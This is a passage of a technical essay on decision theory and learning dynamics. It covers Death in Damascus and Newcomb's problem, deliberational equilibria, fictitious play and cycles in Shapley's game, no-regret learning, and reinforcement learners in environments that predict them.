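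Armendt's Simple Response doesn't require the agent to reach equilibrium, and he adds that deliberation has drawbacks that can make it rational to stop early. He also doubts that anyone could follow the stricter accounts literally, because the exact equilibrium is hard to find when payoffs and reliabilities are uneven. He thinks his shortcut, "just pick", is acceptable on all three accounts, because on each of them the acts are equally good at equilibrium.

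Picking works only if the deliberation is over, because another round would undo the man's choice, whichever city he picked. A person can end the deliberation by packing a bag and leaving, but if a revision loop picks a plan and then triggers another review, the instability returns.

### When indecision is dangerous

In the model, being undecided between the two cities is worth 5, the average of what the cities are worth. Schwarz argues that this value is sometimes wrong. He regards indecision as a state that causes one act or the other, by a process that looks like chance to the agent. If Death can foresee how that process will turn out, the undecided man is certain to die, and his indecision is worth 0. Either city would still be worth 5 to him, because he doesn't know which one Death is waiting in. He would therefore rather choose a city outright, but neither choice is ratifiable, so the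 problem has no equilibrium of any kind.

Schwarz uses another case to argue that Arntzenius can't avoid this by denying that there is any such process. On Arntzenius's view, being undecided is just being uncertain what one will do. In Schwarz's case, Death is right only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man if he ends up unsure of what he will do. Simply choosing either city would give him a 40 per cent chance of survival, whereas deliberating to equilibrium would leave him unsure and so get him killed.

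Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should just pick either city, but isn't sure what the general rule should be. Every option might be forbidden, decision theory might give no verdict, or it might be indeterminate which options are permitted. A theory could also include a backup rule for problems without an equilibrium.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow replied in a comment on Schwarz's post that an equilibrium must exist, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a mathematical result about continuous functions. If indecision is an option that leads to certain death, the equilibrium gives it probability 0 and each city probability one half. But being split evenly between the cities is a state of indecision, so the theory would both require and forbid it. Gallow concludes that followers of Skyrms shouldn't count indecision as an option. Schwarz agrees, but insists that any theory that can recommend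 indecision has to take its penalties into account. Schwarz seems right, because the theorem guarantees an equilibrium only if the status quo is worth the average of the acts, and the sister makes it worth much less.

Insisting on equilibrium can also lead to a bad outcome when an equilibrium exists. Schwarz's "Dionysos in Damascus" adds a third city, Homs, where a torturer is waiting. The god Dionysos has probably predicted where the agent will go, even if she gets there through indecision. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be in the predicted city to give her an unpleasant time. If he predicted Homs, he will poison everyone in Aleppo and Damascus.

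| Agent goes to | Dionysos predicted Aleppo | Dionysos predicted Damascus | Dionysos predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable choice. An agent who expects to go there expects −20, and would expect −25 anywhere else. If she expects to go to Aleppo, she faces a loss of about 1, but Damascus looks slightly better, so Aleppo isn't ratifiable. Damascus fails in the same way. Schwarz finds it intuitively crazy to choose torture to avoid such a small regret, though he notes that one could defend it much as causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes. He also considers treating "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single option, which is ratifiable because an agent who expects to take it has no wish to switch to Homs.

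### Where deliberation starts

Death in Damascus has one equilibrium, and a sufficiently cautious deliberator reaches it from any starting probabilities. In other problems the result depends on where the agent begins. In the Nice Demon problem with a 90 per cent reliable predictor, act 1 is worth 0.1 + 0.8p and act 2 is worth 1.8 − 1.6p, where p is the agent's probability of doing act 1. The two are equal when p is about 0.71. An agent who starts above this value becomes certain of act 1, and one who starts below it becomes certain of act 2 and ends up with twice the expected value.

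In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz asks whether all such equilibria are acceptable, only those the agent could reach by deliberating, or only the best. He prefers the last answer. It would keep the agent from ending up with the worse result, but it requires a way to rank equilibria, which deliberation doesn't provide.

Harper argues the point further with a two-player game. Player 1 can play A, which ends the game and pays her 0.6, or she can play L or R. After L or R, player 2 moves without knowing which she chose. If every option starts out equally likely, L and R are each worth 0.5 to player 1, so she becomes more likely to play A. Her probabilities for L and R stay equal as they shrink, so player 2 has no reason to favour either reply. Player 1 therefore settles on A and gets 0.6.

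Yet R is a poor choice for player 1 if player 2 responds to it well, whereas L would give her a payoff of 1. Harper argues that player 2 should work this out and expect L, and that player 1 should therefore play it. Skyrms's deliberators can reach L only from a more favourable starting point. One could rule out the equal start as irrational, but only by reasoning about what the other player will do. That reasoning would then settle much of what deliberation was supposed to settle.

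### Can an agent predict its own choice?

The model assumes that an agent can have probabilities for her own acts while she is still choosing among them. Skyrms notes that Wolfgang Spohn argues vigorously against assigning probabilities to acts. One reason to doubt the assumption is that probabilities usually get their practical meaning from betting. If somebody offers the man $100 if he goes to Aleppo, the offer itself gives him a reason to go, so the price he would pay for it reflects his power to make himself go as much as his expectation that he will. Others see no conflict, including Alan Hájek in his 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*.

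If the sceptics are right, the loop can't start, because its first step needs a value for p. The objection has less force against Jeffrey's test, which depends only on what the agent would believe if she had settled on an act.

Frank Ramsey held the related view that a person's present choice is never evidence, for that person at that time, about anything in the past. On this view, the man's leaning towards Aleppo would give him no evidence about an entry made weeks ago, so there would be no feedback to make his choice unstable. Evidential and causal decision theory would also agree about Newcomb's problem.

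### An attempt to reconcile the two theories

A more modest proposal, which goes back to Ellery Eells, is that the choice starts out as evidence about the prediction and loses its evidential value as the agent deliberates. Eells assumed that whatever causes both the choice and the prediction must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once she knows these, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. An evidential decision theorist who knows herself this well would take both boxes.

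Skyrms found that deliberation need not end that way. In his model of Eells's idea, the link between act and prediction fades only as the agent becomes certain what she will do. As she nears certainty that she will take one box, taking both starts to look better, and she becomes less sure. She can end up almost sure that she will take one box but still undecided.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes this assumption. He lets the link keep fading even when the two acts look equally good, because the agent is still learning about her own attitudes. Let x be the probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and y the probability that it is there if she takes both. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000x, and taking both is worth $1,000,000y + $1,000. With x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, she leans towards taking one box. As x and y converge, their difference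 eventually falls below 0.001. Taking both is then worth more, and she moves towards certainty that she will take both.

The $1,000 is so small compared with the million that she changes her mind only after the link has almost completely disappeared. Huttegger accepts that this may not happen, for instance if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. He restricts the reconciliation to agents whose beliefs, desires and decision rule fully determine what they do.

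Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, shows that the method needs further assumptions to work on unstable problems. In her version, survival is worth 10, death 0, and the journey to Aleppo costs 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays in Damascus, and y the probability that he is there if the agent goes to Aleppo. For an evidential decision theorist, staying is worth 10x and going is worth 9 − 10y, so the two options are equal when x + y = 0.9.

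If x and y converge on their average, which Khan considers plausible, their sum never changes. An agent who starts with a sum above 0.9 therefore becomes certain of staying, and one who starts below it becomes certain of going. When the book is equally reliable about both cities, the sum is always 1, so the agent stays. The causal deliberator ends up undecided in the same problem. For a book that is right 99 per cent of the time, Khan puts the causal deliberator's equilibrium probability of going at 0.474, though these payoffs give about 0.449. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

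This result does not apply to Newcomb's problem, because the turning point there depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which shrinks as they converge. For the theories to agree about Damascus, x and y would have to converge less directly, and at just the right speed for the agent to reach the causal deliberator's exact probability. Khan considers this way of reconciling the theories forced.

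## What game theory shows about repeated adjustment

In the examples so far, only one party deliberates. Death wrote in the appointment book weeks ago, and Mary either has the lesion or she doesn't. In a game, the other player also revises, so each player's revision changes the other's problem. Whether this mutual adjustment settles depends largely on how settling is defined.

### Settling on average

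The best-response cycle in matching pennies also occurs when the players move simultaneously. If each player chooses the best response to the side the other showed last, play repeats every four rounds forever.

These players react to a single round. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, each player counts all of the other's past moves, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and plays the best response to them. If the mismatcher has shown heads in 12 of 20 rounds, the matcher expects heads with 60 per cent probability and so shows heads. The table follows the matcher in a game where both players start on heads and an indifferent player repeats their last move.

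| Matcher shows | Rounds | Length of run | Matcher's share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1–3 | 3 | 100% |
| Tails | 4–13 | 10 | 23% |
| Heads | 14–31 | 18 | 68% |
| Tails | 32–57 | 26 | 37% |
| Heads | 58–91 | 34 | 60% |

The matcher never stops switching between heads and tails, but the switches become rarer. From the third run on, each run of the same choice is eight rounds longer than the one before. Because the increase is fixed, each new run makes up a smaller part of the whole history, and the share of heads approaches one half. At the end of a run, after t total rounds, the share differs from one half by about 1/√t.

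This is convergence of the average, in which the long-run frequencies approach fixed values. Convergence of play itself requires the moves, or the probabilities with which the players choose them, to stop changing. In matching pennies, fictitious play converges only in the first sense. The game theorist Berger says that fictitious play approaches equilibrium if the players' beliefs, which are the frequencies they have counted, converge to the set of Nash equilibria. Matching pennies meets this condition, although neither player ever randomizes between heads and tails as the equilibrium requires. An opponent who noticed a run of 34 heads partway through could win the remaining rounds of the run.

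The order of the moves can therefore reveal a difference between two records that both have 50 per cent heads. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, point out that a cycling player's moves stay correlated over time for longer than the moves of a player who has settled on a mixed choice. If a language model gives each answer half the time only because of independent random draws, its answers should not be correlated over time.

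Noise can also make play itself settle. Pangallo and colleagues studied a family of learning rules in which players can forget past payoffs quickly or slowly and respond to them weakly or strongly. Players who forget quickly and respond weakly settle on choosing at nearly even odds, which may be far from the Nash equilibrium. Players who respond strongly and adapt fast commonly end up in limit cycles or chaos when the best responses form a cycle, as in matching pennies.

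### Where the average converges

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, one in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Every finite two-player game of this kind has a value v, which is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee with a suitable mixed choice and that the second player can hold the first to. After t rounds of fictitious play, one can calculate two benchmarks:

- M(t), the average payoff of the first player's best single move against everything the second player has done so far;
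- m(t), the lowest average payoff to which the second player could have held the first with a single move, given everything the first player has done so far.

If the counts start at zero, v always lies between m(t) and M(t). Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that m(t) and M(t) both converge to v in every finite two-player zero-sum game, so the frequencies converge to equilibrium. Her proof covers players who update simultaneously and players who take turns. In numerical examples, convergence appeared faster when players took turns.

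Convergence can be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks like 1/√t, as it does in the table above. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with games in which each player has n moves. If the rule for breaking ties is unfavourable, the error in these games can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). With ten moves, cutting the error to a tenth could take ten billion times as many rounds.

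Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges in two-player non-zero-sum games with two moves each, under a particular rule for breaking ties. Under other tie-breaking rules, it can fail to converge in some of these games. Monderer and Sela therefore state the result for non-degenerate games, which have no coincidental ties in their payoffs. Berger later extended it to games in which one player has two moves and the other has any number.

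### Shapley's game

The average can also fail to converge when each player has only three moves. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Shapley gave a game with three possible outcomes and specified only how each player ranks them. The numbers below fit those rankings, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
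| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time and earn 1 on average.

If the players start at row 1 and column 1, the column player does better by switching to column 3. The row player then does better by switching to row 3, and the column player by switching to column 2. Next the row player moves to row 2, the column player to column 1, and the row player back to row 1. The cycle visits six of the nine cells and never reaches the three where both players get nothing.

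Under fictitious play the players go round this cycle more and more slowly. With the payoffs above, they spend 1 round in the first cell, then 3, 9, 24, 63, 162 and 414 rounds in the next six. While the column player shows column 1, row 1 gains 2 units a round on row 3. After the column player moves to column 3, row 3 wins back only 1 unit a round. Undoing the lead therefore takes at least twice as long as the stay that preceded it. Counting the leads left over from earlier stays as well, and ignoring rounding, the length of the nth stay is

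T(n) = 2T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3),

so each stay eventually lasts about 2.55 times as long as the one before.

The stays here grow by a fixed factor, whereas the runs in matching pennies grow by a fixed amount. At the end of each stay, about 61 per cent of all rounds so far have been spent in the latest cell, however long the players have played. The frequencies therefore keep oscillating around the equilibrium, "keeping a finite distance away", as Shapley put it.

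Krishna and Sjöström showed in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* that fictitious play generally cannot converge in a cyclical pattern to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two moves.

All players can do better when play never reaches equilibrium than when it does. In Shapley's game, each player earns at least 1 in every round of the cycle and 2 in many.

### No-regret learning

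A player could aim instead to do as well as the best single move would have done. Regret measures the shortfall. After t rounds it is

R(t) = max over b of (1/t) Σ [u(b, s) − u(a, s)],

where the sum runs over the rounds, a is the player's own move in a round, s is what the others did, and b is a fixed alternative. A learning rule is "no-regret" if R(t) falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do.

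One such rule, multiplicative weights, picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(η × the total payoff the move would have earned so far). η sets how sharply the player responds, and it must shrink over the rounds for regret to vanish. Language models use the same formula to turn scores into token probabilities, but their scores come from the text in their context and may be unrelated to past payoffs.

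Players can have no regret and still never settle on a choice. In the four-round cycle of matching pennies, each player wins twice and loses twice, and would have done just as well by always showing heads. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, cite results in which the averages behave well while play from round to round is periodic or even chaotic.

The natural target for such learners is a correlated equilibrium, which Sorin (2021) traces to Robert Aumann's work of 1974. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of moves from a distribution P that everybody knows, then tells each player privately which move to make. P is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. For every recommended move a and every alternative b,

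Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s) ≥ Σ P(s | a) × u(b, s).

The condition for a correlated equilibrium is Jeffrey's test with the other players' moves as the states, so every recommended move is ratifiable. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' moves are independent.

Shapley's game has a correlated equilibrium in which a mediator picks one of the cycle's six cells at random and tells each player only their own move. If the row player is told to play row 1, the column is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The row player's expected payoff is then 1.5 from row 1, 0.5 from row 2 and 1 from row 3, so following the recommendation is the best choice. The same reasoning applies to the other recommendations. Each player earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium.

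Ordinary no-regret learning doesn't guarantee a correlated equilibrium, in which players are willing to follow a mediator's recommendation after hearing it. It leads to the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which players only have to be willing to follow the mediator before they hear the recommendation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that people often wrongly credit no-regret learners with reaching correlated equilibria.

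A record of play without regret can consist entirely of moves that one of the players would want to change on hearing the recommendation. Suppose the players of Shapley's game spend a third of their time in each of the three cells that pay the row player 2 and the column player 1. The column player earns 1 on average and would also have averaged 1 by always playing any single column, so the column player has no regret. But when the recommendation is column 1, for example, the column player can infer that the row is row 1, where column 3 would pay them twice as much.

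Reaching a true correlated equilibrium requires a stricter rule, one that removes the regret for every possible swap ("each time I chose a, I should have chosen b"). Such rules exist, and they bring the frequencies of the players' combined moves towards the set of correlated equilibria, though the moves themselves may keep changing.

### What players don't know about each other

Players can learn to coordinate their moves but can't reliably learn a Nash equilibrium, even though it requires no coordination. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, trace the difficulty to what the players know. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current choices and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most learning rules are uncoupled, because it is easier to observe what others do than why they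 do it.

The theorem applies to deterministic, smooth rules that run in continuous time and use only the current choices. It assumes that every game in the family under study has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and it requires small disturbances near that equilibrium to die out at an exponential rate. Under these conditions, there are games for which no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all the slightly different versions of the game.

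One example is a game by James Jordan in which three players stand in a ring and each wants their coin to show a different side from the next player's. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that player 3 is indifferent when player 1 shows heads 51 per cent of the time. The new equilibrium has player 1 at 51 per cent and the others still at 50.
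2. A rule that always converges to equilibrium must be at rest at this point in the changed game.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and the rule is uncoupled, so player 1 must also stand still at this point in the original game.
4. The argument works for any value close to 50 per cent and for each player, so in the original game no player corrects a small displacement of their own.
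5. In the matrix that describes the rule near the equilibrium, the diagonal entries are therefore all zero. The eigenvalues of the matrix then add up to zero, but they would all need negative real parts for disturbances to die out.

The argument doesn't assume that players are rational or even that they try to improve their payoffs. It doesn't rule out success in special families of games, such as zero-sum games, where a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own.

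Players can also get around the theorem by using randomness and memory. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) considers players who, in each round, either give a best response to the others' last moves or, with some probability, repeat their own last move. This rule reaches a pure equilibrium in nearly all games that have one, provided that the payoffs contain no ties and there are many players relative to the number of moves each has. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as players are added. The paper doesn't address how long reaching equilibrium takes, and the result doesn't apply to games without a pure equilibrium,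 such as matching pennies. Because the result requires many players, it also doesn't cover two models that keep adopting each other's answers, but an older result by Peyton Young, which the paper cites, does. Young showed that the same rule always reaches a pure equilibrium in games where, from any starting point, some series of best responses by one player at a time leads to one. When two models disagree, one of them switching to the other's answer is enough to reach equilibrium, so if each sometimes keeps its own answer at random, they will eventually agree.

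### Games that defeat every memoryless rule

Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction on knowledge and let rules use every player's payoffs, but the rules must be continuous, deterministic and memoryless. A point is chain recurrent if players who start there and follow the rule can return to it with the help of nudges, however small the nudges have to be. Every fixed point is chain recurrent, and so is every point on a limit cycle. A rule counts as convergent if its chain recurrent points are exactly the game's Nash equilibria.

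They proved that some games have no such rule. In their example, two players have three moves each, and the Nash equilibria form a closed ring in the four-dimensional space of mixed choices. Because the space itself has no hole, a continuous rule can't move every point in it onto the ring while leaving the ring's own points in place, just as one can't pull a disc of cloth onto its rim without tearing it. Under any continuous rule, the players therefore either cycle or settle somewhere other than an equilibrium from some starting points, or drift away from some equilibrium after reaching it.

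This game is degenerate because the ring exists only when certain payoffs are exactly tied. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for those Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works, in which play heads straight for one chosen equilibrium and slows to a stop at any equilibrium. They also show that accepting approximate equilibria can make the problem worse. If the recurrent points must be exactly the choices from which nobody can gain more than some small amount, no rule works for the original game or for any game close enough to it, with or without ties.

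Two of the same researchers returned to the objection with a colleague in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026). They call the original counterexample somewhat unsatisfying because it is degenerate and relies on a very demanding definition of convergence. They argue that the real obstacle is the amount of computation needed. Moving directly to an equilibrium requires finding one first, and no known method does this efficiently in all games.

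They conjecture that if some rule with easy-to-compute steps converged to equilibrium in every game, there would also be an efficient method for finding equilibria (in technical terms, P = PPAD). This is hard to prove because such a rule could take an exponential number of steps. They have proved it for rules that move directly toward an equilibrium. They have also shown that if such a rule had a measure of its own progress that was also easy to compute, this would have consequences that most computer scientists consider unlikely. Every known rule with easy-to-compute steps fails to converge in some game. The rule Nash used in his existence proof, which Skyrms adapted to a single deliberator, can cycle.

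### Predicting the cycles

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a test for which cycles to expect in a continuous-time version of fictitious play. Between two changes of move, each option's accumulated payoff grows at a constant rate, so a full lap of a cycle multiplies the accumulated payoffs by a fixed matrix. The cycle is stable if the matrix has a real eigenvalue above 1 that is larger in absolute value than all the others, and if the corresponding pattern of play spends some time in every cell of the cycle. With the payoffs used above for Shapley's game, this eigenvalue is about 273, so each lap eventually takes about 273 times as long as the one before. In matching pennies the largest eigenvalue is 1, which is why the average can settle there.

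Whether a cycle is stable sometimes doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable if it has more than four steps and no player can gain by a move that leads off it. Shapley's cycle meets both conditions. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that the same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic, which is what multiplicative weights becomes when the steps are very small. These cycles therefore depend more on the game than on one particular way of learning. Checking a proposed cycle is computationally easy, but it isn't known whether finding one is.

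### When the opponent is one's own last choice

In a revision loop, the system responds to its own earlier state instead of another player. Suppose an agent wants to avoid the side of a coin that a predictor expects, and the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. The agent then alternates between heads and tails, repeating the cycle every two rounds instead of four, because only one party is adapting. If the predictor instead expects the side the agent has chosen more often, the agent's choices run heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, tails and so on (the agent again repeats its last choice when the counts are tied). The share of heads approaches one half, as in fictitious play, but no run is ever longer than two. Runs lengthen in matching pennies because there are two learners, each lagging behind the other.

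The distinction between average play and round-by-round play therefore also applies to a single system. An agent that has chosen plan A in half of its rounds may have settled on one plan or may still be switching.

The impossibility results mostly don't apply to a single agent revising its own choices. Uncoupled rules fail because each player adjusts without knowing the other players' payoffs, but a lone agent has no other players. If the merits of its options are fixed, the best option is the same whatever the agent chose before, so an agent that evaluates correctly reaches it in one step. Its best mixed choices also can't form a ring, because any mixture of two best choices is also a best choice.

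A lone agent can still cycle if its evaluation penalizes whichever plan it currently holds. Suppose plan A is worth 10, plan B is worth 8, and a critic subtracts c points from the current plan. If the agent holds plan A and c = 1, plan A scores 9 and plan B scores 8, so the agent keeps plan A. If c = 3, plan A scores 7 and the agent switches to plan B. Plan B then scores 5 and plan A scores 10, so the agent switches back. The agent alternates indefinitely whenever c is greater than 2, the difference in value between the plans. Removing the predictor would stop the switching of an agent that was trying to outguess it, but would not stop this cycle.

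Robinson's theorem also assumes that the players in fictitious play know their payoffs and respond optimally to the full record of past moves. A revision loop may not meet these conditions. A language model with all its earlier drafts in its context has the full record, but its next draft may not be the best response to it. Another assumption fails if the predictor is learning at the same time, because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, a learner faces a fixed problem only while the other agents don't change.

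## AI learners in problems where the environment predicts them

The man in Damascus knows the value of each outcome and how reliable the appointment book is. A reinforcement learner, a program that improves its choices by trial and error, has to estimate the value of its actions from the rewards it receives. Those estimates can mislead it when other parties respond to its habits as well as to its current action.

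*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers make it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. Careful driving will probably look better, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time to each journey. But if the developers then release thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them. Journeys will get longer and some of the safety benefit will disappear. The experiment didn't measure this effect, because other drivers couldn't predict when the car would drive carefully.

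The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, can't represent this. In that model, the reward and the next state of the world depend only on the current state, the act and chance. Bell and colleagues add a dependence on the agent's policy π, which gives the probability of each act in each state. A Newcomblike decision process consists of

- a set S of states and a set A of acts;
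- a rule T(s, a, π) that draws the next state at random;
- a rule R(s, a, s′, π) that draws the reward at random, where s′ is the next state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that sets how much future rewards count.

The examples below have only one state, so a policy is a mixed choice, or a pure one if a single act has probability 1. The predictor forecasts the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. Most of the results require the process to be continuous, meaning a small change in the policy changes the chances of each outcome only slightly. Bell and colleagues think this is often realistic, because an observer who can't read the probabilities off a program can estimate them by running it many times.

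In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, that box holds 10 with probability p. Taking only the opaque box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5, so taking both is better by 5 at every p. But the agent's average earnings over both choices are 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes only the opaque box.

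### What a value-based learner can settle on

A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each act a. After taking act a and receiving reward r, it replaces Q(a) with (1 − s) × Q(a) + s × r, where s is a step size between 0 and 1. The learner can turn these estimates into choices in two common ways.

- An ε-greedy learner does its top-rated act with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries one of the others at random.
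- A softmax learner does act a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), much as a language model draws tokens.

Designers usually shrink ε or the temperature T towards zero, so that the learner explores less as its estimates improve.

Let q(a, π) be the true average reward of act a while the agent follows policy π. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges to π, then

π(a) > 0 only if q(a, π) ≥ q(b, π) for every act b.

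They call such a policy strongly ratifiable. Strong ratifiability is Jeffrey's test applied to a policy, and also the condition for a deliberational equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually stops choosing acts it rates clearly below the best, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the learner kept using an inferior act, it would eventually rate that act below the best and move away from the policy.

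In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a learner that settles on a policy gets a reward of 5 when it could have gotten 10. The loss is far larger in another of their examples, where act 1 gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − ½)² and act 2 gives −100(p − ½)², with p the probability of act 1. The best policy is p = 0.505, which gets about 0.5 on average. But act 1 always gives 1 more than act 2, so the only policy a learner can settle on is p = 1, which gets −24.

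These results require the learner to keep trying every act. A learner that stops trying some acts satisfies only the weaker condition that the acts it still uses are equally good. Any policy of always choosing the same act, including taking one box, meets this condition because it uses only one act. A learner could therefore keep taking one box because it had stopped finding out what taking both boxes would pay.

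Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. They don't prove that learners find such a policy, and some learners can't.

### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner can't do this, because it nearly always goes to the city with the higher estimated reward. Suppose that city is Damascus. Death then nearly always waits there, so the learner's rewards are close to 0 and its estimate for Damascus falls. An occasional trip to Aleppo earns 10 and raises the estimate for Aleppo. Eventually Aleppo has the higher estimate, so the learner starts going there, and Death starts predicting Aleppo. The theorem about convergence directly implies that an ε-greedy learner that never stops exploring can't converge to any policy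 in this problem.

A softmax learner can choose evenly between the cities, but it can fail on other problems. Bell and colleagues constructed one such problem, the Repellor Problem, which has three acts and one strongly ratifiable policy, an even mixture. Close to that mixture, the learner gets a bonus for whichever act it already favours, so small imbalances grow. Further away, the reward for each act depends on how often the learner does a different one, which drives the policy round in a circle. Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the policy does not converge. The proof covers softmax learners with a falling temperature, and others whose choices become ever more sensitive to small differences in their estimates.

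A policy that never settles can still choose each act with a stable long-run frequency, as fictitious play does in matching pennies. Bell and colleagues prove that, for learners that become almost entirely greedy, all acts with positive long-run frequency must give the same reward when chosen every time. In Death in Damascus, each city gives a reward of 0 when the agent always goes there, so this result allows both cities to have positive frequency.

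### A milder outcome in Aleppo

Bell and colleagues simulated an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, then Aleppo is worth 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p and Damascus is worth 10p. Both are worth about 6.67 at p = 2/3. This is also the best policy, because the average reward, 20p − 15p², peaks there. The uneven solution makes learning easier to detect in the simulations. A softmax learner at a high temperature chooses nearly evenly whatever the rewards are, so a 50–50 solution would be hard to distinguish from having learned nothing.

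The temperature on trial n was n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 trials, since a learner that always went there would value it at about 5. With 20,000 runs for most settings, the learners reliably reached the stable policy if they cooled slowly enough. The success rate had a kink at α = 0.5, which remained with 510,000 runs per setting near that value.

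Slow cooling plays much the same role here as caution did for Skyrms's deliberator. To go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, a softmax learner must rate it higher than Damascus by T × ln 2, which is only 0.07 when T = 0.1. A learner that cools quickly becomes this sensitive to small differences while its estimates are still rough. A few unlucky visits can leave Damascus with an estimate below 5, and the learner then rarely returns to correct it.

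An ε-greedy learner can't match the stable policy even on average. Always choosing Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and always choosing the other city gives 0, so the restriction on frequencies rules out lasting shares of two-thirds and one-third. If exploration is spread out in the ordinary way and the frequencies settle, another of the theorems implies that the learner goes to Aleppo almost every time, for a reward of about 5.

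### Rock-paper-scissors with a heavy loss

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. If the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper becomes the best move. If both mostly play paper, scissors becomes the best move, and if both mostly play scissors, rock does.

Bell and colleagues simulated five runs of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01. The learner kept moving between the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the last, as in Shapley's game. They believe, but have not proved, that the frequencies never converge. They also conjecture, with support from another five runs but no proof, that slow-cooling softmax learners have no stable policy here either.

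It isn't clear that a learner should settle in this game. An agent that always plays the same move always draws and earns 0. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the lowest average of any policy. A learner midway through a long run of rock is doing nearly as well as possible, though its estimates will eventually lead it to switch.

### Choosing a whole policy

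These learners evaluate each act separately, using the probabilities that their current policy produces. A learner could instead evaluate whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this second kind come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box.

A recent program of this kind is the infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities among them, and it judges a policy by the worst case in the set:

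value of π = the minimum, over the set, of λ × E(reward) + b.

Here λ is the weight on a hypothesis, E(reward) is the average reward it predicts, and b is the value carried forward from possibilities that observations have ruled out. The agent compares a list of candidate policies, including mixed ones, and picks the one with the highest value.

Aryal and colleagues tested the approach on Newcomb's problem with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. If the predictor is right with probability r, always taking one box is best when 10(2r − 1) > 1, or r > 0.55, and the agent changed its policy at that threshold. They say the approach is also optimal in Death in Damascus and its asymmetric version, but give no figures. In these problems they told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The agent succeeds because it compares policies, and it would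 lose that success if it reviewed individual acts, because taking one box isn't ratifiable.

When the infra-Bayesian agent did have to learn, its pessimism could help or hurt. In one experiment, in some worlds the better of two options carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds had this trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that had assumed only 1 per cent of worlds had it. When 1 per cent of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's shortfall was 39.6 and the Bayesian agent's was 0.4.

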